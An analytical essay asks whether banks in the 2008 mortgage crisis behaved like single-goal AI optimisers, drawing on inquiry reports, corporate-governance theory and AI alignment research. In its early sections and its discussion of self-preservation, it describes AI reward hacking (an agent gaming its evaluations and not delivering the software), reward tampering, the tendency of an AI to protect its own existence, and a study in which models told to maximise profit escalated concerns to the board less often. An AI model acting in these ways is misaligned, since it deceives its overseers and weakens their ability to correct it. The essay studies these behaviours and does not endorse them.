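# What the 2008 mortgage crisis shows about profit-seeking companies as models of goal-directed AI

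## The mortgage business before 2008 and the comparison with AI

The financial crisis of 2008 started with American home loans. Lenders had issued millions of mortgages that borrowers could not keep paying, and banks had turned those mortgages into securities that financial firms across the world bought, often with borrowed money. When house prices fell, the losses ruined some of the largest firms in the United States and Europe and made creditors afraid to lend to the rest.

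Some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence think that profit-maximising companies already behave as a powerful AI system with one badly chosen goal would, considering other people's interests only so far as they affect that goal. The mortgage business is a good test of this claim because the firms openly sought profit, the harm was very large, and official investigators later obtained many of their internal documents. It is also an awkward case for the comparison, because the firms did so much damage to themselves. Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual collapsed, which a really capable profit-maximiser would presumably have avoided.

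### Who compares companies with AI, and what they infer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states, "For a corporation, reward is profit." Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning.

An objective is whatever a system's designers, or an organisation's owners, set it up to increase or achieve. Reinforcement learning is a common way to give an AI system an objective. The system tries something, a person or a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to do more of whatever scored well. More exactly, training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is near zero, the system learns to choose whatever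 brings the largest immediate reward.

People can only score what they can measure, so the reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, as loan volume can be for good lending. Proxies have real advantages, as *Against Proxy* grants, and it is hard to imagine running a large organisation without them. But a system can sometimes score well without doing what the proxy was meant to capture, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economic model of firms that delegate work to AI agents, gives the example of an agent that is supposed to produce software but uses its computing capacity to pass performance evaluations and does not deliver the software. Misalignment is the broader term for any gap between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want.

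Bengio and colleagues compare AI systems to companies. Society wants a company to maximise profit while obeying the law, but the company may instead look for loopholes, or break the law where nobody will notice. They give the example of large teams of lawyers working on legal tax avoidance. A company may even try to influence the law itself, which they liken to reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that hands out its reward. They infer that harmful reward hacking requires only a goal with gaps in it, not malice, and that more capable systems will do more of it. They base the second claim on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Raising a proxy for what people want gives them more of what they want at first, because the two go together. Past some point, the proxy keeps rising while people get less of what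 they want. A stronger optimiser can push further past that point.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that normally sat at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the end of the level. Banks could fail in either way, because profit might be the wrong goal to set for them, or because their staff might have learned to pursue something that had only coincided with profit in the past.

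Paul Christiano's March 2019 post *What failure looks like* uses companies to illustrate a forecast about AI. Reducing reported crimes is easier to optimise than preventing crime, because it is easier to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap between easy and hard-to-measure goals, since it can try huge numbers of strategies against any measurable target. Profit is one of the proxies he lists. In his scenario, companies at first deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but later make their profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. The scenario describes what happens if people fail to solve the problem. In the discussion under the post, Christiano said his median expectation was a world that solves it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

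If Bengio and colleagues are right, we should find mortgage firms exploiting gaps in rules. Christiano's argument implies that we should find a measure that once tracked good lending but stopped doing so as firms optimized for it more heavily.

Another version of the comparison treats the manager as the AI and the investor as the programmer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who calls AI alignment "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance" because investors, like programmers, cannot write down a rule for every situation. Economists call this the agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interest and not their own. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects this problem to specifying rewards for AI. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* is more pessimistic about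 oversight, because companies give their executives and directors stock options, so the people who should restrain the company have the same reward function as the company.

These versions are easy to confuse, but the crisis shows how they differ. A bank that cheats borrowers to enrich its shareholders is misaligned with society, while one whose traders enrich themselves and leave the shareholders with nothing is misaligned with its own owners. It is much less clear that the second bank was maximising profit at all.

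*The Profit Alignment Problem*, an experimental study of September 2026, tested profit-seeking in AI directly by instructing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to maximise profitability. Models given the instruction rated the same scenario as less severe than they did without it, and the rate of escalation to the governing board fell by 13.9 percentage points. The instruction did not tell the models to ignore safety, and an equally forceful safety objective produced no comparable shift. This is evidence about AI systems working for companies. It does not establish whether a company itself resembles an AI system, and there are serious objections to that idea.

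### How a mortgage travelled from borrower to investor

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), a ten-member panel, in May 2009 to establish the causes of the crisis. According to its *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the financial sector earned 27% of all US corporate profits by 2006, up from 15% in 1980. Mortgages passed through many companies on their way to the final investor.

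A couple in Nevada might want a house they cannot quite afford. A mortgage broker finds them a loan and collects a fee when they sign. The broker has lent nothing and loses nothing if they default, and so has a reason to overlook bad news about them, as Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011) point out in *Dissenting Statement*. The loan may be one of the newer kinds, whose initial payments do not cover the interest, so the debt grows. The couple expect to refinance once the house has gone up in value. If it goes down instead, they can lose the house and whatever they put into it.

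A lender such as New Century or Countrywide provided the money for a mortgage and made its profit by selling the loan, which passed most of the risk of default to the buyer. Hennessey and colleagues concluded that lenders who could resell a mortgage did not care about its quality.

In securitisation, the buyer pools the loan with many others and sells investors claims on the repayments. Some buyers were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies with a government mission to support mortgage lending. They guaranteed their securities and so kept the risk of default. Others were Wall Street banks, which took a fee and sold the risk in ranked slices called tranches. Repayments go to the top tranche until it has been paid what it is owed, then to the next one down, so the bottom tranche takes the first losses. Rating agencies such as Moody's graded the tranches from AAA down to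 BBB and below, and charged for each deal.

The top tranches sold easily but the lower ones did not, so the industry "created the investor", as a banker quoted in the FCIC's chapter *The CDO Machine* put it. This investor was the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, which bought the BBB and similar tranches of many mortgage pools, pooled them and issued new tranches, most of which the agencies rated AAA.

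A hypothetical example shows how a CDO could turn BBB tranches into AAA securities. Suppose it holds ten BBB tranches of equal size, each with a 5% chance of losing everything. The CDO's top slice covers the safest 70% of the total, so its holders lose money only if four or more tranches fail. The chance of that is about 0.1% if the tranches fail independently, but 5% if they all fail together. The banks argued, and the agencies agreed, that pooling would make joint failure unlikely. When the housing market declined, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across many regions at once.

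The bank that assembled a CDO earned a fee on the sale. It bore the risk of the tranches for the six to nine months it took to collect them, but bore none after that if it sold everything. Chris Ricciardi, who had run the CDO desk at Merrill Lynch, told the FCIC that he did not track how his CDOs performed after underwriting them. *The CDO Machine* describes the bankers' incentives as "volume equaled fees equaled bonuses". The CDO's manager, who picked the tranches, earned a regular fee based on the dollar amount of assets.

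CDO tranches could themselves be repackaged into other CDOs. The FCIC traced one of Citigroup's mortgage pools into a CDO called Kleros Real Estate Funding III, which the Swiss bank UBS underwrote, and found that at least half of the Kleros tranches below AAA went into other CDOs. Hedge funds often bought the bottom tranches. The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts under which it collected regular premiums and promised to cover any losses on a tranche. In return for this steady income, AIG took on a risk that would come due all at once.

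Brokers and CDO salesmen in this chain took fees and passed the risk to others, but not everyone did. The heaviest losses fell on big CDO arrangers, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG. These firms had kept or insured the super-senior slices, which ranked above even the AAA ones. They did so because they believed their own models; a seller who knew the slices were bad would not normally have kept so many of them.

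Debt made these holdings dangerous. Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its owners' capital, so a bank with $40 billion of assets, funded by $1 billion of capital and $39 billion of borrowing, has a leverage of 40 to 1. A 1% rise in the assets earns the owners $400 million, a 40% return before interest, and a 1% fall loses them the same amount. A 2.5% fall wipes out their capital. Suppose $7 billion of the borrowing is in overnight loans, which the bank must renew every day, and the lenders refuse to renew them. If the bank raises the $7 billion by selling assets at 5% below book value, it has to sell assets with a book value of about $7.4 billion, and it loses more than a third of its capital in a day.

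The example is not extreme. By one measure, the five major investment banks had leverage as high as 40 to 1 in 2007, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. Worth's *Lessons from the Fall* reports that the commission put the combined leverage of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at 75 to 1, counting the loans they guaranteed.

### From the peak in house prices to the rescues

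US house prices peaked in 2006 on the usual national indexes, and the crisis reached its height two years later. Most of the dates below come from the chronology by Hennessey and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2007 | Bear Stearns hedge funds with heavy investments in mortgage securities collapse |
| August 2007 | The first shocks reach the wider financial markets |
| December 2007 | The US recession begins |
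| March 2008 | JPMorgan agrees to buy Bear Stearns, with a Federal Reserve loan and loss protection |
| 7 September 2008 | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| 15 September | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy; Merrill Lynch has just agreed to a sale to Bank of America |
| 16 September | The Federal Reserve approves an $85 billion loan to AIG; the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund holding Lehman debt, falls below $1 a share |
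| 19 September | The government announces a $700 billion rescue programme |
| 21 September | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley get permission to become bank holding companies, under Federal Reserve supervision |
| 25 September | Regulators take over Washington Mutual |
| 3 October | The rescue programme becomes law |

Ten large institutions failed, nearly failed or changed their legal form in September 2008. Employers then cut more than 700,000 jobs a month through the winter, and unemployment reached 10.1% in October 2009. By the time the FCIC reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

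### What the inquiries concluded

The FCIC published its findings in January 2011, but its members disagreed. A separate Senate inquiry produced a bipartisan report. *Investigating the Financial Crisis* (Bean, 2016), a memoir by that inquiry's staff director, explains that the inquiry used case histories: Washington Mutual for the lenders, the Office of Thrift Supervision for the regulators, Moody's and Standard & Poor's for the rating agencies, and Goldman Sachs for the investment banks. Its staff collected over 50 million pages of documents. However, the split in the FCIC is more instructive on the general question of blame.

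A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, six of its ten members, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and resulted from "human action and inaction", not from "computer models gone haywire". The warnings included rapid growth in risky lending and widespread reports of predatory loans. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent mortgage standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the investment banks hold more capital, but neither did. Inside the firms, managers took on too much risk with too little capital and let mathematical models replace judgement. Pay too often rewarded quick deals and short-term gains, "from the corporate boardroom to the mortgage broker on the street".

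The majority accepted that firms would seek profits, but also expected them to make decent products and behave well. They complained that pay, boards and regulators had all stopped holding firms to those standards. In AI terms, their account describes bad proxies and failed oversight at least as much as a bad objective.

They found that regulators had trusted large firms to avoid fatal risks out of self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect that an advanced AI pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect its own existence, since it can achieve little once someone has switched it off. But self-preservation did not keep the banks from fatal risks, which is awkward for the comparison. Either the banks were poor optimisers, or the people making the decisions were optimising something other than the banks' long-run profit.

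Three Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority had written "more an account of bad events than a focused explanation". They listed ten essential causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. China, other developing countries and the oil exporters had saved more than they invested at home, and the surplus flowed to America and Europe, which made loans to risky borrowers cheap. Their best evidence is that Britain, Spain, Ireland and Australia also had housing bubbles, that some of those countries made little use of American-style securitisation, and that banks failed in European countries with stricter supervision than America's.

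In their dissent, Hennessey and colleagues argue that no single cause, including financiers' greed, is enough to explain the crisis. This is a good argument against blaming profit alone, since banks wanted profit before the bubble too. But the dissenters still fault brokers' pay and "appallingly bad risk management", and say that some managers knowingly bet their firms on house prices while others did so without realising it. This distinction matters for the comparison with AI, because a firm that makes such a bet unknowingly is a poor example of an agent pursuing a goal.

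The fourth Republican appointee, Wallison (2011), dissented alone, arguing in *Dissenting Statement* that there would have been no crisis without US government housing policy. In 1992 Congress required that a share of the mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought be loans to people on low and moderate incomes. The required share began at 30%, rose to 42% in 1995 and 50% in 2000, and was 56% by 2008. Wallison holds that the two companies, together with banks and lenders under other federal programmes, could find enough borrowers only by lowering their standards. He argues that this led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans by 2008, half of all US mortgages, and that government bodies or firms acting under government direction held or guaranteed 19.2 million of them. He writes that these lenders sought the loans "not for purposes of profit" but to meet an obligation.

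If Wallison is right, the mortgage crisis shows little about profit-maximisers, but there are reasons to doubt him. The Center for American Progress, a think tank of the opposite political camp, pointed out in reply that his case depends on a count of 27 million risky loans, which comes from his colleague Edward Pinto. Pinto classed as subprime any loan to a borrower with a credit score below 660, including many that the lenders and the standard industry data recorded as prime. Even on Pinto's figures, private lenders and Wall Street account for $1.9 trillion of the $4.6 trillion in risky loans, which is 41% by value, though only 29% by number. The commission's majority found that Fannie Mae took on many risky loans in pursuit of market share, profits and bonuses. The other three Republicans pointed to the bubbles abroad and judged that housing policy was not enough to explain the crisis.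 Wallison replies that the foreign bubbles deflated with only small losses on housing loans, but this does not explain the European bank failures.

One part of the comparison with AI still holds in his account. A quota for loans to poorer households is also a proxy, in this case for lasting home ownership, and he says lenders met it in almost every year by making loans that could not last. The quota came from Congress and the housing department rather than from shareholders.

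## How to tell whether an organisation pursues a single goal

Wallison and the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about why firms took on risky mortgages, but both described organisations as having aims. It is not obvious what that means, because a bank has no mind of its own and the thousands of people who work there want different things.

### What it means for a bank to want something

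The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what such an agent would do. He called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by working through its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. If such predictions keep turning out to be right, then on Dennett's view the thing really does have those beliefs and desires.

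We can often predict what a bank will do by treating it as a rational agent. When its own borrowing costs rise, for example, we can predict that it will soon charge more for mortgages, without knowing who sits on its pricing committee. Economists explain what firms do in the same way. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if the best explanations need the assumption that firms are rational agents, we have provisional grounds for believing it. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

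For List, though, successful prediction is only evidence of agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the ability to act on its beliefs to get what it wants. A bank plausibly has all three, in its accounts and risk reports, its targets and budgets, and the staff who act on them. List regards such organisations as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

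A group can meet these conditions without pursuing any one thing very hard. One of List's examples is the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company. List would hold the company itself responsible, as an agent, but such sloppiness doesn't show a company relentlessly pursuing a goal. The comparison with AI needs a stronger kind of agent, which we can call a goal-directed optimiser. We predict its conduct best by assuming that it picks whatever action most advances one stable objective.

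### A credit committee that contradicts itself

Defining a bank's views as the views of most of its staff is simple but causes a problem, as an example adapted from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows. Ann, Bill and Carol sit on a credit committee that is supposed to approve a loan if the borrower's income and the collateral (here, the house) are both sound, and otherwise to refuse it.

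| | Income sound? | Collateral sound? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. It votes by majority to accept the income and the collateral but to refuse the loan, which its own rule requires it to approve. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

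The committee could vote only on income and collateral, then apply the rule to the results. It would then make the loan against the judgement of two of its three members. If it voted only on the loan instead, it would refuse, but without any reason that a majority accepts.

A committee can even make a loan that every member would refuse. Suppose the rule also requires a good credit history, and for each of the three requirements, a different member doubts that the borrower meets it. All three members would refuse the loan, but if they vote on the requirements one at a time, each passes by two votes to one and the committee makes the loan. List and Pettit give a case with this structure, in which workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device.

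The votes don't have to happen on the same day either. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A bank's board could end up in the same position if it voted to expand mortgage lending, then voted not to raise new capital, and later had to decide how much capital to hold against each loan.

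List and Pettit prove that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge two propositions and also whether both are true. No procedure can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of views if it must handle any combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. To get that guarantee, the group has to relax at least one of these conditions, for instance by letting its votes on income and collateral determine its decision on the loan.

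This is a good reason not to determine a firm's position by counting its employees' opinions, but a much weaker reason to think that any particular bank had a coherent position. A bank can go on contradicting itself, or it can let one senior executive decide, in which case its view of the loan is just that executive's view. The theorem also covers only the group's judgements, so it doesn't establish what the group wants. A perfectly consistent credit committee might be trying to benefit shareholders, help borrowers or increase its own bonuses.

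Some philosophers start from the individuals instead. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts group agency with a conception, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, of how individuals synchronise their intentions. We can study the banks without settling whether groups have minds. We only need to test whether assuming a single goal predicts the banks' behaviour better than other assumptions do.

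### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

They illustrate the measure with a mouse and a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A random guesser gives each direction a probability of 0.5. A forecaster who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. Each forecaster's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse did. The random guesser scores −0.69 and the other forecaster −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness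 towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

In general,

MEG(π, U) = max over p in P(U) of E_π[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual pattern of choices, and U is the goal we suspect, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. The system makes choice d in situation s, where it has n options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E_π averages over what the system actually does. P(U) is a set of forecasts, one for each level of success at U that a system could achieve. Each forecast is the most random pattern of choices that achieves that level, so we assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these forecasts give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero,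 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain.

In principle, the measure can distinguish the pursuit of profit from the pursuit of a proxy such as loan volume. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants will repay and half will default, that the lender can tell which are which, and that a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses. If the lender approves everyone, it scores 0.69 per decision for loan volume and zero for profit, because assuming that it wants profit does not help us predict its decisions. Now suppose that house prices are rising so fast that every loan makes money. The same lender then scores 0.69 for both goals, so we cannot tell from its decisions during the boom which one it was pursuing.

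MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a goal may predict conduct well only because it correlates with the real goal in the conditions we have observed. They suggest that changing the conditions might distinguish the two, but leave that to future work.

Scoring a real bank is difficult for other reasons too. The analyst has to run different policies in the system's environment and record what happens, but nobody can rerun 2006 with a more cautious Citigroup. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst includes. If a bank's executives were pursuing their bonuses and we measured only the share price, we might find little sign of a goal. Counting the bank's own actions as outcomes, on the other hand, would make it look perfectly goal-directed towards doing whatever it did.

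The formula also describes random mistakes better than mistakes caused by false beliefs. A bank convinced that house prices could not fall nationwide would make the same mistake on thousands of loans, and no value of β describes that well. The formula also scores a system that reliably chooses the worst action as high as one that reliably chooses the best, so a bank that consistently made the worst choices for its shareholders would appear strongly directed at shareholder value. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this.

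According to one of their theorems, if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. So a bank that cared only about its value in ten years could look short-termist if this year's results captured everything it was doing for the future. Mortgage lending doesn't meet that condition, because a loan can bring in a fee now and a loss three years later. A bank's decision whether to make such a loan would therefore help show whether it puts this year's results or its later value first.

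Later researchers have worked mostly on language models. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* did not separate what a system could do from what it tried to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that success at a task may reflect ability more than goal-directedness. It uses subtasks to estimate each model's abilities, then compares the model's performance on the whole task with that estimate. The equivalent test for a bank would check whether its staff could recognise a bad loan when asked, and then whether the bank used that skill when it lent.

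Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model as it moved across a grid towards a target. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, and found in its internal activity a rough map of where the model and the target were. Its moves broadly fitted that map. They conclude that researchers need to examine a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour. A bank's closest equivalent to internal activity is its emails, minutes and risk reports. Investigators have many of these for the mortgage firms, which helps, though people write such documents with readers in mind.

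### Four models of a bank

We could describe any conduct as maximising something if we were free to choose the goal afterwards. A better approach is to choose a few rival models beforehand and look for cases where their predictions differ.

The shareholder model treats the bank as a single optimiser of shareholder value, meaning what the bank is worth to its shareholders. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, describes the steps such an agent would need to carry out. It observes its situation, lists the actions open to it, predicts the profit from each and takes the one with the highest predicted profit. Holtman then adds compliance officers, who remove illegal actions from the list, however profitable. A bank with effective compliance officers is still an optimiser, but it should look for profit only within the law.

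In the insider model, the bank is a coalition of people who each want to be paid. Executives, traders and loan officers cooperate while it suits them, and the bank's conduct results from their bargains and bonus formulas. This is an extreme form of the agency problem. These people optimise a great deal, but shareholders' interests affect what they do only where somebody's pay depends on those interests.

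The routine model involves much less optimising. People at the bank do what they did last year, trust the models that everyone else trusts, and believe what their colleagues believe. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he would have paid no particular attention to a multibillion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage securities. On the routine model, the reason is that people at banks did not worry about highly rated securities, and his statement is not evidence of greed or cunning.

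Finally, in the selection model, the pressure comes from outside the firm. If one lender requires proof of income and its rival does not, brokers take their customers to the rival, the careful lender shrinks, and after a few years most new mortgages come from firms that don't require proof. This can happen without anyone at those firms planning it. Reinforcement learning is somewhat similar, because training also strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the system was aiming for a high score.

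Real banks probably fit more than one of these models, since a trader can chase a bonus by following a routine that competition has spread through the industry. But the models lead to different expectations about AI. The banks are examples of powerful agents with one goal if the shareholder model fits best, but better examples of people trusting a bad measurement if the routine model does.

### Four tests

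The models disagree on four questions, which give us tests of survival, unity, response and dose.

| Test | Shareholder model | Insider model | Routine model | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: does the bank protect its own existence? | Yes, unless a gamble is worth more to shareholders | Only as far as insiders' pay depends on it | It tries, but misses unfamiliar dangers | Careful banks lose business in the boom, and the rest meet the crash |
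| Unity: do its parts pull the same way? | Yes | Not where their pay rewards different things | Mostly, because they share beliefs | No clear prediction |
| Response: does conduct change when evidence changes? | Promptly | When the evidence affects pay | Late, usually after losses | The mix of firms changes more than any one firm does |
| Dose: do banks tied more tightly to the goal show more of the predicted conduct? | Yes, for ties to shareholders | Conduct follows pay formulas instead | Little effect | Conduct follows competitive pressure instead |

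Survival is an imperfect test of whether a company pursues a single goal. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so they may benefit from a gamble that endangers their bank. A bank that knowingly took such a gamble would be risking its own survival to serve its owners.

List points out that a group whose members disagree deeply about its direction, or struggle for power, can still be an agent if we need that assumption to explain what it does overall. Who wins these disputes is therefore better evidence of whether an organisation pursues a single goal than the fact that they occur. When a risk officer objects to a trader's profitable trade, the shareholder model implies that the bank will side with whichever of them is right about shareholder value, while the insider model implies that it will side with whichever has more power over other people's pay.

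The response test is probably the best of the four because it helps to distinguish bad goals from bad beliefs. An optimiser with a false belief should change course soon after it learns the truth. The video-game experiment with the moved coin was a test of this kind, and the AI failed it. Banks faced a similar test when house prices started falling in 2006. A bank may understand the news and still be unable to sell what it holds, so new purchases are better evidence than old holdings.

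The dose test takes its name from medicine, where a drug that works should usually do more at a higher dose. If pursuing shareholder value caused the reckless lending, banks whose managers had stronger reasons to pursue it should have lent more recklessly. The test requires comparing many banks, and its results are easy to misread. Banks that already wanted to take risks may have chosen to pay their managers in shares, so a link between share pay and reckless lending would not by itself show that the pay caused the lending.

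### The prediction that self-interest would keep banks safe

The best-known forecast from the shareholder model came from Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years. He told Congress in 1994 that nothing about federal regulation made it superior to regulation by the market. Under this model, a bank has a strong reason to avoid loans that could ruin it, because its owners lose money when it fails. Its loan officers know far more about their borrowers than a government supervisor can. Banks also lend to and trade with one another, so each has a reason to check that the others are sound. If all this is right, supervisors have little to add.

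On 23 October 2008, five weeks after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told a congressional committee that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest, himself especially, were "in a state of shocked disbelief" (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2010). Questioned by the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, he said he had been wrong to presume that banks were best placed to protect their own shareholders. He said he had found a flaw in his picture of how the world works, although considerable evidence had supported that picture for 40 years or more, and he still did not fully understand what had gone wrong.

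He still maintained that derivatives markets, apart from credit default swaps, were working well, and he offered two explanations for the failure in mortgages. First, many lenders and securitisers thought they could sell loans so quickly that their shareholders' capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the loans. Second, the banks' risk models generally used data from only the past two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". He said capital requirements would have been much higher if the models had included data from periods of stress.

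Both explanations are compatible with banks that wanted only profit. Greenspan's forecast assumed that banks wanted to preserve their shareholders' capital, that they understood the risks, and that their staff acted accordingly. At least one of these assumptions was false at the banks that failed, but the failures do not show which. They are strong evidence against a shareholder model in which the bank is well informed, acts as one and protects its owners' long-run wealth. They are much weaker evidence against a model in which the bank sought shareholder value but badly misjudged house prices, or knowingly gambled because its shareholders' losses were limited. The insider, routine and selection models all allow for banks that ruin themselves, so the failures alone are not enough to choose between them either.

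Greenspan's 40 years of evidence may also have been weaker than he thought. While house prices are rising, we would expect banks to make money and survive under any of the four models, just as the lender that approves everyone looks like a profit-maximiser when every loan is repaid. Greenspan complained that the banks' risk models were based on data that included too few bad times, and the same complaint applies to some extent to his own model of the banks.

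At the hearing, Greenspan proposed that securitisers should have to keep a meaningful part of the securities they issue. That would help if firms sold bad securities because they had nothing to lose, but the big CDO arrangers kept a great many super-senior slices and misjudged them anyway. He later put more weight on capital and collateral. In remarks reported in PBS's *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-Up to Crisis*, he argued that regulators have a "woeful record" as forecasters and should require financial firms to hold more of both against shocks that nobody can foresee. This should help whether a bank's losses come from greed, habit or competition.

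## What goal the banks were given

In his forecast, Greenspan assumed that banks would work for their shareholders and that shareholders would not want their bank to risk ruin. Lawyers and economists have argued about the first assumption for decades. The second can be wrong when a bank owes a lot of money.

### The argument for a single objective

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Its best-known defence is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), which argues that an executive works for the owners, who generally want "to make as much money as possible" while obeying the law and ethical custom. Friedman argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff and deciding how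 to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. He may also do it badly, since someone who is good at running a company may not know whether holding down its prices would reduce inflation.

Friedman's objective requires the company to stay within "the rules of the game", which he took to mean open competition without deception or fraud. Holtman's compliance officers place a similar limit on an optimiser. A lender that invented its borrowers' incomes would break Friedman's rules, so its losses would not refute him, but they would be evidence on whether people told to maximise profit within limits respect those limits in practice.

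The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) why executives might not pursue the owners' profit. If a founder who owns a whole company spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office, he bears the full cost. If he has already sold 90% of the shares, he bears only $10,000 of it, and he will probably spend more on such things. The other owners can watch him, or pay him in ways that make him care about the value of the shares, but both are expensive and neither works perfectly.

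Jensen and Meckling described the company as a meeting point for contracts among people who each have their own aims, rather than as an agent with a goal. They warned that asking what a firm's objective should be is misleading, because a firm is not a person. Their paper did much to spread the idea that managers should serve shareholders, but its description of the firm is much closer to the insider model than to the shareholder model.

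Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, gave a different argument, that purposeful behaviour requires a single objective because nobody can maximise two things at once. A manager told to increase both profits and employment can defend closing a factory because it raises profits or keeping it open because it saves jobs, so the owners can never show that he failed. Someone could combine the two into one score by deciding how many dollars a job is worth, but that score would itself be a single objective.

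I think this is a good argument against vague mandates but a weaker one for any particular objective, since a manager can be fully accountable for meeting a harmful target. Jensen's case for market value also relies on the claim that social welfare is highest when every firm maximises its total market value, provided there are no monopolies or externalities. An externality is an effect on outsiders that a firm does not pay for or get paid for. A large bank's collapse has enormous externalities, so Jensen's condition does not hold for large banks.

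In *The Shareholder Value Myth*, Cornell law professor Lynn Stout (2012) rejected the whole approach, arguing that "the shareholder" is a misleading abstraction. Some shareholders plan to sell next month, and others plan to hold for decades. Some have most of their money in one company, while others own a piece of nearly every large company. Many would give up some profit for the company to behave ethically. Stout argued that a company that aims at today's share price serves only the most short-sighted and selfish shareholders. The results she listed include executives who borrow and pay out cash "until they teeter on the brink of insolvency" and lobby for permission to speculate in risky derivatives.

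That is a fair description of several banks in 2007, but showing that devotion to shareholders caused their conduct requires comparing banks that were more devoted to shareholders with banks that were less so. Two economists argue in Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* that when shareholders care about more than money, a company can raise its market value and leave them worse off. They suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy. The company would still work for its shareholders, but it would no longer optimise one number.

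### What American law requires

If companies had a legal duty to maximise profit, the comparison with an AI system's programmed objective would be fairly close. People usually cite *Dodge v. Ford* as the case for such a duty. Henry Ford's car company had a large cash surplus, and he stopped its special dividends to expand its factories and cut prices. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In 1919 Michigan's supreme court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

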